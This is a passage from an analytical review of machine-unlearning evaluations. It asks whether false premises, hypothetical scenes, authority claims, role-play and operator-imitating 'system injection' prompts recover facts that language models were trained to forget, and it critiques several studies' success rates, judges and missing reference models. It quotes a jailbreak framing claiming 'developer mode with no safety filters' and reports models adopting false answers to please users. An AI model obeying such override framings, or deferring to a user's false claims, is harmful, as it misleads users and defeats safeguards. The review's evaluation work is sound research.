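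Llama still adopted the false answer 56.6% of the time on questions it had answered correctly, compared with 77.5% for DeepSeek, 93.2% for Claude, 96.2% for Gemini and 98.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was almost the same, 98.3%, on questions it had got wrong. The gap between known and unknown facts was statistically significant only for Llama.

GPT-5.5 still retained the knowledge of who directed those films, since it adopted the false answer only 6.1% of the time when told to rely on its own knowledge. Its answers changed with what the user appeared to want. So if a researcher tells a model that Quintela was born in Lima, asks where she was born and gets "Lima" back, the result is almost no evidence about whether the weights still encode Lisbon.

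## What a response to a false premise can prove about stored knowledge

Adopting a false premise reveals little about what a model knows, but a correction looks more informative. Suppose a researcher tells an unlearned model that Marta Quintela was born in Lima, and the model replies that she was born in Lisbon. The argument that it still holds the fact has three steps:

1. A model that holds a fact reacts to a denial of it differently from a model that never learned it.
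2. The unlearned model reacts like a model that holds the fact.
3. Therefore, the unlearned model holds the fact.

A model's response to a false premise would prove that it still stores the fact only if a model that never learned the fact could not respond the same way. Such models sometimes do respond that way, because they guess, pick up hints in the prompt or work the answer out from other facts. Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that its response is hard to interpret.

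### Lucky guesses

The guess rate is how often a model that never learned a fact gives the right answer. It is probably above zero for Quintela. Her name sounds Portuguese and Lisbon is Portugal's largest city, so a model that never saw her biography might well guess Lisbon.

The guess rate on TOFU is surprisingly high. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama reference model the 400 questions in the largest forget set. Its answers disclosed the supposedly forgotten information 23.75% of the time, compared with 98.25% for the model trained on all the authors. GPT-4o judged the answers and was told to ignore anything a model could plausibly guess from the question. The researchers also wrote indirect questions that left out names and exact dates, such as one about the career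 of the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. On these, the rate was 3.60% for the reference model and 15.60% for the fully trained model.

Some of these hits are easy to explain. Asked how Baku had inspired the invented author Elvin Mammadov, the reference model mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, which is close to the recorded answer and is what anyone might say about Baku. It also answered correctly that nobody had adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen, which is true of most authors. Other hits are harder to explain. The model said correctly that Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a member of the LGBTQ+ community and that Aysha Al-Hashim sometimes wrote historical fiction. Kim and colleagues think the model had picked up tendencies from the authors it did see. GPT-4 wrote all 200 biographies, so the 180 in the retain set are a good guide to the other 20.

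Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found the same thing using negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns an answer a higher probability. TOFU's reference model scored between about 0.5 and 2 on the forget set, while new questions that no model had trained on scored about 8. They call TOFU's facts "style-inferable".

The guess rate also rises with the number of attempts. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) sampled many answers to each TOFU question from 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The reference model, which never learned the facts, gave the right answer in 16.9% of single samples, but at least once in 128 samples for 62.2% of questions. A model unlearned with NPO scored 20.6% and 74.5%. The 74.5% alone therefore doesn't show that NPO left most of the facts in place, because the reference model reached 62.2% without having learned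 them.

It is safer to measure the guess rate than to calculate it from the number of options. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a study of models working from incomplete notes, showed models only the list of possible answers to a logic puzzle, without the clues. Picking at random would be right about 30% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B was right in 17% of 24 trials and Grok 4.3 in 4%, because the models often declined to answer or stuck with an earlier answer.

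Developers can fix the guess rate in advance. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes a test that relies on random noise planted in the training data. For a model that never encountered the noise, the test statistic follows a standard normal distribution, so no reference model is necessary. The same idea would work for biographies. If a dataset's designer drew each author's birthplace at random from 100 cities, a model that had not seen the biographies would name the correct city about 1% of the time, even if it was good at inferring birthplaces from surnames. This method doesn't help with facts that a model has already learned from the web.

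### Prompts that give the answer away

A false premise contains information about the true answer. "Quintela was born in Lima" indicates that the answer is a city, and perhaps a capital. A model that treats the premise as a likely trick can reject Lima and name another capital that fits her surname.

If a fact has only two possible values, denying one implies the other. A model told that Quintela's mother is dead can correct the statement only by saying that she is alive. A model that rejects almost any presupposition, as OLMo-3-7B did, could therefore "correct" many such premises without knowing anything about the author. Questions with many possible answers are much better tests of stored knowledge.

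*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case in which a program adjusts part of the input until the model produces a chosen text. This method made unlearned models produce TOFU answers, but it worked about as easily on models that had never trained on TOFU. It could even make a model produce long strings of random characters. The answers came from the program's search, which was given the target text.

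A researcher who tries a hundred false premises and reports only the one that led to "Lisbon" makes a milder version of this mistake. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the premises before seeing any replies and giving the same prompts to the reference model.

### Facts the model can work out

If the retain set still contains the statements about Quintela's brother, a model could reject Lima by reasoning from them. The reference model could do the same. The question is then useless as a probe, because a correct answer no longer shows whether a model stored the fact or deduced it.

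This problem is much harder without a reference model. Yang and Yeung prove that two cases can look identical to a tester without one, even though the retained data imply the fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs between the cases, so no rule based on those observations can be correct in both.

They also propose a way to recognize deducible facts. The tester takes the base model, which has not learned any of the facts, puts the supporting evidence in its prompt and measures the probability it assigns to the answer. If that probability is nearly as high as it is for the model that learned the fact directly, the fact is probably deducible. In a controlled experiment, this estimate's ranking of cases closely matched that of a real reference model, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A researcher could use the estimate to drop deducible facts from a set of false premises,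 but only if they can find the supporting evidence.

### Damage from unlearning

Some unlearned models give responses that mean almost nothing. When Kim and colleagues asked a model unlearned with RMU about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, its reply began "The accuracy is not as of the diverse programming 26". On direct questions, RMU disclosed 4.00% of the answers, NPO 8.50% and gradient difference none. All three did far worse than the reference model, which scored 23.75% without ever having seen the material.

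Reisizadeh and colleagues saw something similar on the biology questions in WMDP. Their NPO model stayed at 26% accuracy however many times they sampled it. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time.

Damage from unlearning can also make a model seem to retain knowledge it has lost. The model might reject the premise about Lima because it now rejects any statement about a novelist. Evaluators can check this by testing false premises about authors in the retain set and about newly invented authors whom no model has learned. If the model contradicts those just as readily, its rejection of Lima as Quintela's birthplace is not evidence that it still stores Lisbon as the answer.

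Yang and Yeung built this kind of control into their tests. They taught small models made-up facts and unlearned some of them. They then compared how each unlearned model scored, relative to the base model, on the forgotten facts and on 16 similar facts it had never seen. General damage should affect both groups, whereas remaining knowledge should make only the forgotten facts more probable. The test flagged the model that still had the knowledge in all 45 training setups and wrongly flagged the reference model in only one.

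Even an unusual response that occurs only with the forget set may not involve the fact itself. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) distinguishes between hiding an answer and hiding the attempt to remove it. If a model refuses every question about Quintela but answers questions about other obscure novelists, an outsider can infer that she was an unlearning target. That is a privacy problem, and it gives the outsider information about the forget set that the reference model lacks, but it doesn't reveal where she was born.

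### Comparing the true answer with an unmentioned wrong one

A suppressed fact may still affect a model's probabilities even if it rarely appears in the model's replies. A better test for this than the probability of "Lisbon" alone, after the premise about Lima, is to compare it with the probability of a wrong answer that the prompt doesn't mention either. Porto is a reasonable match, since it is another Portuguese city that Quintela's surname might suggest. The comparison helps because the model may copy "Lima" from the prompt, which lowers the probabilities of both Lisbon and Porto.

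Let $x$ be the prompt with its false premise, $o$ the true answer and $w$ the matched wrong answer. With $P_U$ for probabilities in the unlearned model and $P_R$ for those in the reference model, the measure is

$$D = \log\frac{P_U(o \mid x)}{P_U(w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_R(o \mid x)}{P_R(w \mid x)} .$$

The first term is the log-odds of the true answer against the wrong one in the unlearned model. The second removes any preference a model would have without having learned the fact, such as one based on the surname.

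In an example with invented numbers, the unlearned model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.06 and Porto 0.01, so its log-odds are $\log(0.06/0.01) \approx 1.79$. The reference model gives them 0.02 and 0.015, so its log-odds are about 0.29. The difference is about 1.5, so the odds of Lisbon against Porto are roughly 4.5 times as high in the unlearned model, but that model would still name Lisbon in only about 6% of its replies.

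Some kinds of damage also leave the measure unchanged. If unlearning had made both cities ten times less probable, at 0.006 and 0.001, $D$ would still be 1.5. Damage that affects the two cities differently would change $D$.

Whether 1.5 is a large difference depends on how much reference models vary among themselves. On TOFU, they vary little in aggregate. Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using forget-set questions that neither model in a pair had seen, and found no detectable difference, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. Scores for individual facts vary more. Yang and Yeung retrained the same reference model several times and measured the shift that 90% of facts stayed within. It ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across five model families, with a median of 0.93. These figures are in natural-log units, like $D$, but they concern one answer instead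 of a pair, so the comparison is rough. On that comparison, 1.5 would exceed the variation in a typical family but fall within the variation in the least stable one. A researcher should therefore train several reference models or average over many facts.

The wording of the answers also matters. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU. Forget Quality improved greatly when they scored paraphrased answers, as the benchmark does, but was far worse when they scored the original answers, some of which the model still reproduced word for word. In the Quintela example, a researcher should at least add up the probabilities of "Lisbon", "Lisboa" and "the Portuguese capital", and use more than one wrong city.

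Cho and colleagues sample replies from the unlearned model and the reference model instead of choosing answers themselves. They then measure the probability that each model assigns to the other's replies. By this measure, many unlearned models ended up further from the reference model than they had been before unlearning. This is a good test of whether two models behave alike, but a large distance could come from remaining knowledge or from gibberish. $D$ is signed, and a positive value means that the unlearned model favors the truth more than the reference model does.

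A positive $D$ doesn't show that the false premise helped reveal anything, so the researcher also has to calculate $D$ for the plain question, "Where was Marta Quintela born?" If $D$ is 1.5 both with and without the premise about Lima, the model probably holds some information about Lisbon, but the premise didn't help reveal it.

### A definition based on perturbed inputs

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, give a formal definition of residual knowledge that also compares an unlearned model with a reference model. Their subject is image classifiers. For a forgotten image $x$ with correct label $y$, they make many slightly altered copies $x'$, each within a distance $\tau$ of the original, and calculate

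$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]} ,$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model and $a$ is the reference model. If the unlearned model recognized 80 of 100 altered copies and the reference model 50, the ratio would be 1.6. A value above 1 indicates residual knowledge. The average over all forgotten images gives a score for the whole forget set.

In one experiment, the researchers removed half the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With barely visible noise added, more than 7% of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge. On a smaller version of the dataset, one unlearning method came close to the reference model on the usual accuracy measures, but its residual knowledge ratio stayed above 1. On the full dataset, gradient ascent had a ratio below 1 even without noise, another sign that it had forgotten too much.

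Hsu and colleagues say that a ratio of exactly 1 can occur only when the two models are identical. That seems too strong, because two models could recognize the same number of altered copies without recognizing the same ones. The average can also mislead, since ratios above and below 1 within a forget set could average to 1.

The ratio would be 0.06/0.02, or 3, for the invented Quintela figures. It is simpler than $D$ because it needs no matched wrong answer, but it is more sensitive to damage. If both cities became ten times less probable in the unlearned model, the ratio would fall to 0.3 while $D$ stayed the same.

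A false premise, like noise in an image, changes the input without changing the right answer. But a premise such as "Quintela was born in Lima" also introduces a specific wrong answer, which random noise does not. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts. Hsu and colleagues leave the extension to language models as an open problem, so their results support comparing models on altered inputs in general, but they are not evidence that false premises work as probes.

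### How much a correction proves

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the original argument. It is the probability that the model gives the right correction if it holds the fact, divided by the probability that it does so if it does not hold the fact, which is the guess rate. Multiplying the prior odds that the fact is stored by this ratio gives the odds after a right correction. The table uses invented figures and starts from a 50% chance that the fact is stored.

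| Guess rate | How often a model holding the fact corrects the premise | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the fact is stored, after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 18 | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 14% |

If models that hold the fact usually correct the premise, a correction is strong evidence of storage at a guess rate of 5% but hardly any evidence at 60%. The lower rows allow for suppression, which may stop a model from giving an answer it still stores. One correction is then only weak evidence, even at a low guess rate. In the last row, a correction is evidence against storage, because a suppressed model would name Lisbon less often than a model that was guessing.

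In Kim and colleagues' figures, the fully trained model answers 98.25% of ordinary TOFU questions correctly, against a guess rate of 23.75%. That gives a correct answer a likelihood ratio of roughly 4, which would raise an even chance that the model has the knowledge to about 80%. The indirect questions have a much lower guess rate, but the ratio is again about 4 because the fully trained model also answers far fewer of them. A harder question therefore isn't necessarily a better probe. Both ratios come from a model that has had no unlearning. They are also averages across questions, and naming the profession of an author's father is surely better evidence than praising the culture of Baku.

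Correct answers about several different facts can together be strong evidence of stored knowledge. If each answer has a ratio of 4 and the guesses are independent, three answers have a combined ratio of 64. Asking about Quintela's birthplace three times does not have this effect, because a model that guesses Lisbon based on her surname will probably guess it every time.

### How little silence proves

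Suppose a model reveals a stored fact in 5% of trials. The chance that it never reveals the fact in 20 independent trials is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the researcher initially put the probability that the fact was stored at 50%, and a model without it would never guess correctly, 20 failures would lower that probability only to about 26%. Repeated samples from one prompt may be even less informative, because a model trained to refuse that wording might refuse all 20 times and still answer a different question.

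As a model is sampled more times, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that it has stored a fact, and a failure to produce one becomes stronger evidence that the fact is missing. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU results, the model trained on all the authors answered correctly in 28.8% of single samples, against 16.9% for the reference model, a ratio of 1.7. With 128 samples, the two models gave at least one correct answer on 88.6% and 62.2% of questions, and the ratio fell to 1.4. The fully trained model gave no correct answer on only 11.4% of questions, compared with 37.8% for the reference model. Failing 128 times is therefore moderate evidence that a fact is missing, while failing once is almost none. Even this evidence is weakened by the possibility of suppressed knowledge, because a model with suppressed knowledge would fail more often than the fully trained one.

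Statistical tests for remaining knowledge have the same limitation. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, 322 of 820 unlearned models passed the comparison with never-learned facts, but only 28% of those were close enough to the never-learned level for the variation between retrained models to account for the difference. The researchers also built models that only suppressed knowledge, leaving the weights unchanged and subtracting a fixed amount from the score of each forgotten answer just before the output. In 12 of 45 setups, such a model passed every check that relied only on its outputs, though it retained all of its knowledge.

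## False, hypothetical and persuasive contexts tried on unlearned models

No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment of telling an unlearned model and the reference model the same false thing about a forgotten fact and comparing their replies. Researchers have instead given unlearned models hypothetical scenes, claims of authority, true hints, and false statements alongside true ones. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about false premises, but some reveal problems that a direct test would also face.

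### True and false sentences in the same prompt

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, came closest to the missing experiment. They made Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, forget the answers to 200 TOFU questions. They used UNDIAL as well as NPO and RMU. UNDIAL trains the model toward altered probabilities for the forgotten answers instead of only penalizing them. They then asked each question again with the true answer and one to five sentences contradicting it in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

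| Method | No context | 1 false sentence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| UNDIAL | 33.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picking a sentence at random | – | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 17 |

NPO and UNDIAL stayed near 60% regardless of the number of false sentences, so something led them to favor the true one, possibly residual knowledge. But Peng and colleagues describe adding the true sentence before the false ones, and if the prompts kept that order, a model that favored the first sentence would have done just as well. This comparison doesn't include a reference model, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

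This test also differs from one with a false premise because the prompt contains the true sentence, so a model that answers correctly may have copied the answer. If the prompt instead says only that Marta Quintela was born in Lima, which is false, a model that replies "Lisbon" must have got the city from somewhere else.

Other work covers parts of the missing experiment separately. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to a model's weights, has one task in which the edited model must withhold a single fact and another in which it must resist a confident error such as 26 + 52 = 75. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) studies unlearning behaviors, such as giving in to a mistaken user, rather than facts. On questions where the model had no belief of its own, unlearning with a method called PACT reduced how often it went along with false suggestions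 from 58% to 4% in one setting and from 45% to 2% in another. The model had become less willing to defer without learning the answers, and it also agreed less often with users who were right. A model could likewise reject the premise about Lima because it is less willing to defer.

A yes or no answer can also mislead. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes two models' replies to a TOFU question after unlearning. One model wrongly answered "no". The other answered "yes", which looks like memory, but the book it named doesn't exist.

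### Eight kinds of prompt

Gupta and colleagues tried a much wider range of prompts, but none contradicted a forgotten fact. They used TOFU's 40-question forget set, which covers two authors, and four unlearning methods: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which penalizes the true answer while rewarding a plausible alternative. They used an automated attack called REBEL, in which a second model writes each prompt and rewrites it if it fails. A judge model trained on TOFU scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the recorded answer it reveals, and any score above 0.2 counts as a success. The table gives the success rates in percent, with Forget Quality in the last row.

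| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| System injection | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
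| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Forget Quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |

The model's average before unlearning was 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had achieved little. Gupta and colleagues' Microsoft Research blog post on the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported the result as "up to 84.3% of tests", but that figure is for RMU, which had the lowest Forget Quality of the four methods. The other three, all with a Forget Quality above 0.91, averaged between 72.8% and 75.3%.

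### What the hypothetical frame added

The hypothetical prompts are the closest of the eight to a counterfactual premise. One asked the model to "imagine a world where all information is freely available" and then to say how an expert in that world would describe the gender identity of Nikolai Abilov, one of the two authors.

The direct prompts are a natural comparison because they add little to the question. One began "Based on your training data, answer the following question" and ended by asking for the full factual answer. Each of the 40 questions is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the hypothetical prompts succeeded on one more question than the direct prompts for NPO, one fewer for SimNPO, two more for AltPO and the same number for RMU. In total, the hypothetical prompts succeeded 130 times out of 160 and the direct prompts 128 times.

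A difference of two replies is not evidence that the imaginary scene helped. Something else might also explain those two replies, because the hypothetical prompt about Abilov included the claim that the model was in developer mode with no safety filters. Authority prompts succeeded somewhat more often, with 137 successes, and system injection prompts, which imitate instructions from the model's operator, succeeded 140 times.

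Direct prompts are nearly plain questions and succeed 80% of the time, so the exact plain questions might do almost as well. Gupta and colleagues evaluate plain English questions with Forget Quality, which is based on probabilities, and the attacks with a judge that reads replies. They don't report the judge's scores for the plain questions. Some of the contrast between SimNPO's Forget Quality of 0.999 and its 74.7% success rate may therefore come from the change of measure rather than the prompts.

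The researchers also asked plain questions in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. But this test used a different measure, ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The leak rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese for all four methods. If the models replied in those languages and the researchers compared the replies with English answers, even a correct reply would have scored close to zero. The researchers caution against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

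The lower rates for multiple choice are also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a restricted answer format makes recovery harder, but the one multiple-choice prompt they print has no options. In it, they ask for "a neutral summary of the possible answers", which would encourage a model to stay vague.

### How the study counted a leak

One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing the judge's scores and disagreed with the judge on three. The ten replies covered all four methods and all eight kinds of prompt.

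In the first of these, the question was what the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the other forgotten author, did for a living. The recorded answer is that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The SimNPO model's reply was that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored it 0.739. The reply repeats 11 of the recorded answer's 14 words in the same order, but it lacks "florist", "game" and "developer", the three words that give the parents' occupations.

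The second disagreement was over Abilov's genre. The RMU model wrongly gave it as computer programming, but the reply scored 0.213 and counted as a leak. In the third, the SimNPO model gave the correct answer, that Abilov identifies as LGBTQ+, but the reply scored 0.190 and counted as a failed attack. Another reply, which credited Abilov with books on the programming language C#, scored 0.189.

No threshold would have matched the annotator's labels on more than eight of the ten replies. The false reply about the parents scored higher than all but one of the correct replies, and the correct reply about Abilov's identity scored almost the same as the nonsense about C#.

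Gupta and colleagues also point out that the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L across all 1,280 replies. That is weak support for the judge, because the false answer about the parents would also score well on ROUGE-L for its shared words. Ten deliberately chosen replies are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and its errors on them go in both directions, so the success rates could be too high or too low.

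### Kuwait City and the missing reference model

Gupta and colleagues use an example to show that a high Forget Quality can coexist with a leak. They used an authority prompt to ask the SimNPO model for the city and country where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the model correctly answered "Kuwait City, Kuwait".

The example is a poor choice because "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti" and Kuwait City is the country's capital. A model never trained on the biography would probably give the same answer, so the guess rate must be high. Some of the audited questions are nearly as easy. One is about Al-Kuwaiti's gender, and "male" is a safe guess for someone called Basil. Another is about how Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity has influenced his work, and its wording contains most of the answer.

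The study reports an attack success rate of 87.5% for the model before unlearning, which is roughly an upper limit, but it gives no rate for a reference model to serve as a baseline. Kim and colleagues' reference model produced 23.75% of TOFU answers in reply to plain questions, and repeated attempts and a low threshold would raise that rate by an unknown amount. If a reference model scored 30% under these attacks, SimNPO's 74.7% would mean that most of the forgotten material could still be extracted, whereas a reference score of 70% would mean that SimNPO had leaked almost nothing beyond guesses.

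Some of the replies are much better evidence of residual knowledge than the one about Kuwait City. When asked how Abilov's parents' professions had influenced him, the NPO model reproduced the recorded 27-word answer exactly, including his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The AltPO model repeated word for word that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. A model never trained on these sentences might name the prize by chance, but it would be very unlikely to reproduce the 27-word answer that way. The NPO model's weights therefore still contained at least some of the text it was meant to forget.

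The pattern of leaks across methods also counts a little against guessing as the main explanation. If most successes were guesses, the easy questions should have leaked under every method, but scores for the same question and kind of prompt correlated between methods at only −0.02 to 0.29. Errors by the judge would also lower these correlations, so they can't replace a comparison with a reference model.

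### Persuasive wording

Authority prompts did slightly better in that study. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, examined persuasive wording more systematically, using facts about Harry Potter and about United States senators between 2000 and 2010. For each subject, they had GPT-4 rewrite each of 300 questions as an emotional appeal, a logical argument and a request from an authority. The authority version of "What house was Draco Malfoy in?" was addressed to "a Hogwarts records official".

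They used two unlearning methods on four models. WHP, which Eldan and Russinovich developed for the Harry Potter books, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on retained material. Three judge models classified the replies as factual, non-factual or hallucinated. The table shows the percentage of factual replies to the original question and then to the authority version.

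| Model | Harry Potter, WHP | Harry Potter, GA+KL | Senators, WHP | Senators, GA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 7.0 → 13.7 | 4.3 → 20.7 | 6.0 → 5.7 | 4.7 → 9.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.7 → 12.7 | 9.0 → 25.3 | 6.0 → 8.3 | 6.0 → 19.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.3 → 37.0 | 16.0 → 33.0 | 38.0 → 43.0 | 20.0 → 34.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 23.7 → 18.3 | 16.0 → 31.7 | 30.3 → 48.7 | 19.7 → 36.3 |

Authority wording raised recall in 14 of the 16 cases, by as much as 18 percentage points. The gains were larger and more consistent after GA+KL, where recall rose in all eight cases. Under WHP, recall fell by about 16 questions out of 300 for LLaMA-2-13B on Harry Potter, and by a negligible one question for OPT-2.7B on senators.

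The emotional and logical rewordings seem to have lowered recall about Harry Potter. After GA+KL, the original questions averaged about 11% and the authority versions about 28%, but the average over all four versions was 13.1%, so the emotional and logical versions must have averaged about 7%. The same calculation for WHP gives about 11%, against 17% for the original questions. For senators, however, the emotional and logical versions together produced higher recall than the original questions. A researcher who tries one persuasive wording could easily make a fact harder to recover.

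Part of the advantage of authority wording could come from the names it adds. Shah and colleagues measure what they call entanglement, meaning how closely the people and things in a prompt are connected to the center of the subject. They build a graph that links entities appearing together in the books or in senators' Wikipedia articles, choose a set of central entities and calculate

$$E(x) = \sum_{n} f(n)\,0.85^{\,h(n)} ,$$

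where $f(n)$ is the number of times prompt $x$ mentions entity $n$ and $h(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central entity. A prompt that names only a minor character two links away scores $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$. If it also names Harry, who is central, the score rises to 1.72. Authority versions had the highest average score for both subjects, so they gave the models more to work with than the original questions did.

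The researchers tested whether the names matter by rewriting prompts to mention more or fewer of them without changing the question. For instance, "the legislation" might become the name of the bill. For prompts with low entanglement scores, adding names raised recall from 11% to 69% under WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% under GA+KL. For prompts with high scores, removing names lowered recall from 74% to 12% under WHP and raised it from 37% to 62% under GA+KL.

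Shah and colleagues infer that WHP suppresses the knowledge but leaves it in place, whereas GA+KL damages the knowledge itself. They think repeated gradient ascent does the most damage to the parts of the network that many forgotten facts share, so well-connected facts are affected most. That is plausible, but not all the results fit. Authority versions have more entanglement, which should lower recall under GA+KL. In a regression on all 28,800 replies, authority wording also cut the odds of a factual reply by about 23% with entanglement held fixed. Yet recall under GA+KL rose in all eight cases.

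The regression may be too simple because it assumes authority wording has the same effect on all the models, including those with no unlearning. It could therefore miss an effect that appears only after GA+KL. The persuasive tone and the added names have also not been cleanly separated, and there is no reference model.

These results suggest caution with false-premise tests, which also add names to the question. For example, "Quintela was born in Lima" mentions a city that the plain question does not. If the model's recall changes, the cause may be the extra name rather than the contradiction. A true statement of the same length that also mentions Lima could serve as a control, such as "Quintela's publisher has an office in Lima."

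### True facts as hints

A prompt can also supply facts about the forgotten subject without stating the answer. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, using TOFU's 40-question forget set and including a reference model. In one version, the question followed two other true question-and-answer pairs about the same author. In the other, the user gave two true facts, the model thanked the user, and the user asked the question. The table shows the ROUGE-L overlap with the recorded answer.

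| Model | Two question-and-answer pairs | Two facts in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Reference model | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Gradient difference | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

The reference model reached about four fifths of the original model's score without having learned the answers. Much of the overlap must therefore come from grammar, repeated names and what the hints suggest. A second measure, the overlap in runs of four words, separates the two models better. With question-and-answer pairs, it was 0.224 for the original model and 0.104 for the reference model.

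SimNPO is the clearest case of residual knowledge here. It scored well above the reference model on both measures, and slightly above the original model when the facts came in an earlier turn. NPO scored below the reference model. Gupta and colleagues found almost the same attack success rate for these two methods, 74.7% and 72.8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models separately, but it suggests that comparing unlearned models with a baseline can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in raw success rates.

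Cong and colleagues treat lower scores as better and conclude that EASE, their own method, is the most robust. But they also argue that unlearning should reproduce the predictions of a model trained only on retained data, and by that standard EASE does badly in this test. With question-and-answer pairs, its score was 0.173 below the reference model's, while the original model's was only 0.098 above it.

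EASE also shows why a low leakage score can't establish that knowledge was removed. It leaves the original model's weights unchanged and uses two small helper models to adjust the output scores as the model writes. The system with the lowest leakage in the table therefore still contains everything the original model learned, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge.

They don't report results for the plain questions alongside these, so the hints may have added little or nothing. The test does show which models retain more than the reference model under these prompts.

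### When a model cannot use what the prompt tells it

All these probes depend on an unlearned model still being able to use information in its prompt. Peng and colleagues found that it often can't do this for the facts it has unlearned. In their main experiment, they put the recorded answer in the prompt, told the model to answer from the given context and asked the question. A judge model marked the replies right or wrong, and agreed with a human on 97.5% of 120 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct replies from Gemma-2B-IT after it had unlearned 200 questions.

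| Method | Without the answer in the prompt | With the answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 37.5 | 94.0 |
| UNDIAL | 39 | 82 |
| NPO | 19 | 81 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 |

RMU did almost as poorly on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where only 5% of replies were correct with the answer in the prompt. Standard tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem. On Gemma, RMU scored 0.60 on TOFU's measure of performance outside the forget set, the highest of these methods. But when the prompt contained Al-Kuwaiti's full name and asked for it, the model produced strings of unrelated words such as "demon demon demon".

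NPO's failures are less obvious. One prompt said that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and asked where she grew up. The NPO model answered Tokyo and went on to describe that city's geological history. The reply is fluent and confident, but Tokyo appears in neither the prompt nor her recorded answer.

This can happen because nothing in NPO's penalty limits its effect to answers that come from memory, and RMU disrupts the activations for forgotten text even when that text is in the prompt. Peng and colleagues largely repaired the damage by adding a third term to the loss, which keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt supplies the fact. With this term, RMU's accuracy rose from 0% to 99% when the answer was in the prompt but only to 1% when it wasn't, so a model can lose the ability to recall a fact and still be able to read it from a prompt.

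This makes a false premise harder to interpret. Suppose a prompt includes the false premise that Hina Ameen grew up in Lahore, and the reference model repeats "Lahore" while the unlearned model outputs "Tokyo". A conflicting memory might cause that answer, but the unlearned model also output "Tokyo" when the prompt gave the true city, Karachi, so the answer isn't evidence that it retains that fact. An RMU model might fail to repeat any false premise about a forgotten author simply because it can't form a sentence about her.

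A failure to correct the premise is no more informative. If the model can't output "Karachi" even when the word is in its prompt, its failure to mention Karachi after a false premise doesn't show that the fact is gone. Before using a false premise, a researcher would need to check that each model can repeat the true answer from a prompt, and exclude those that can't.

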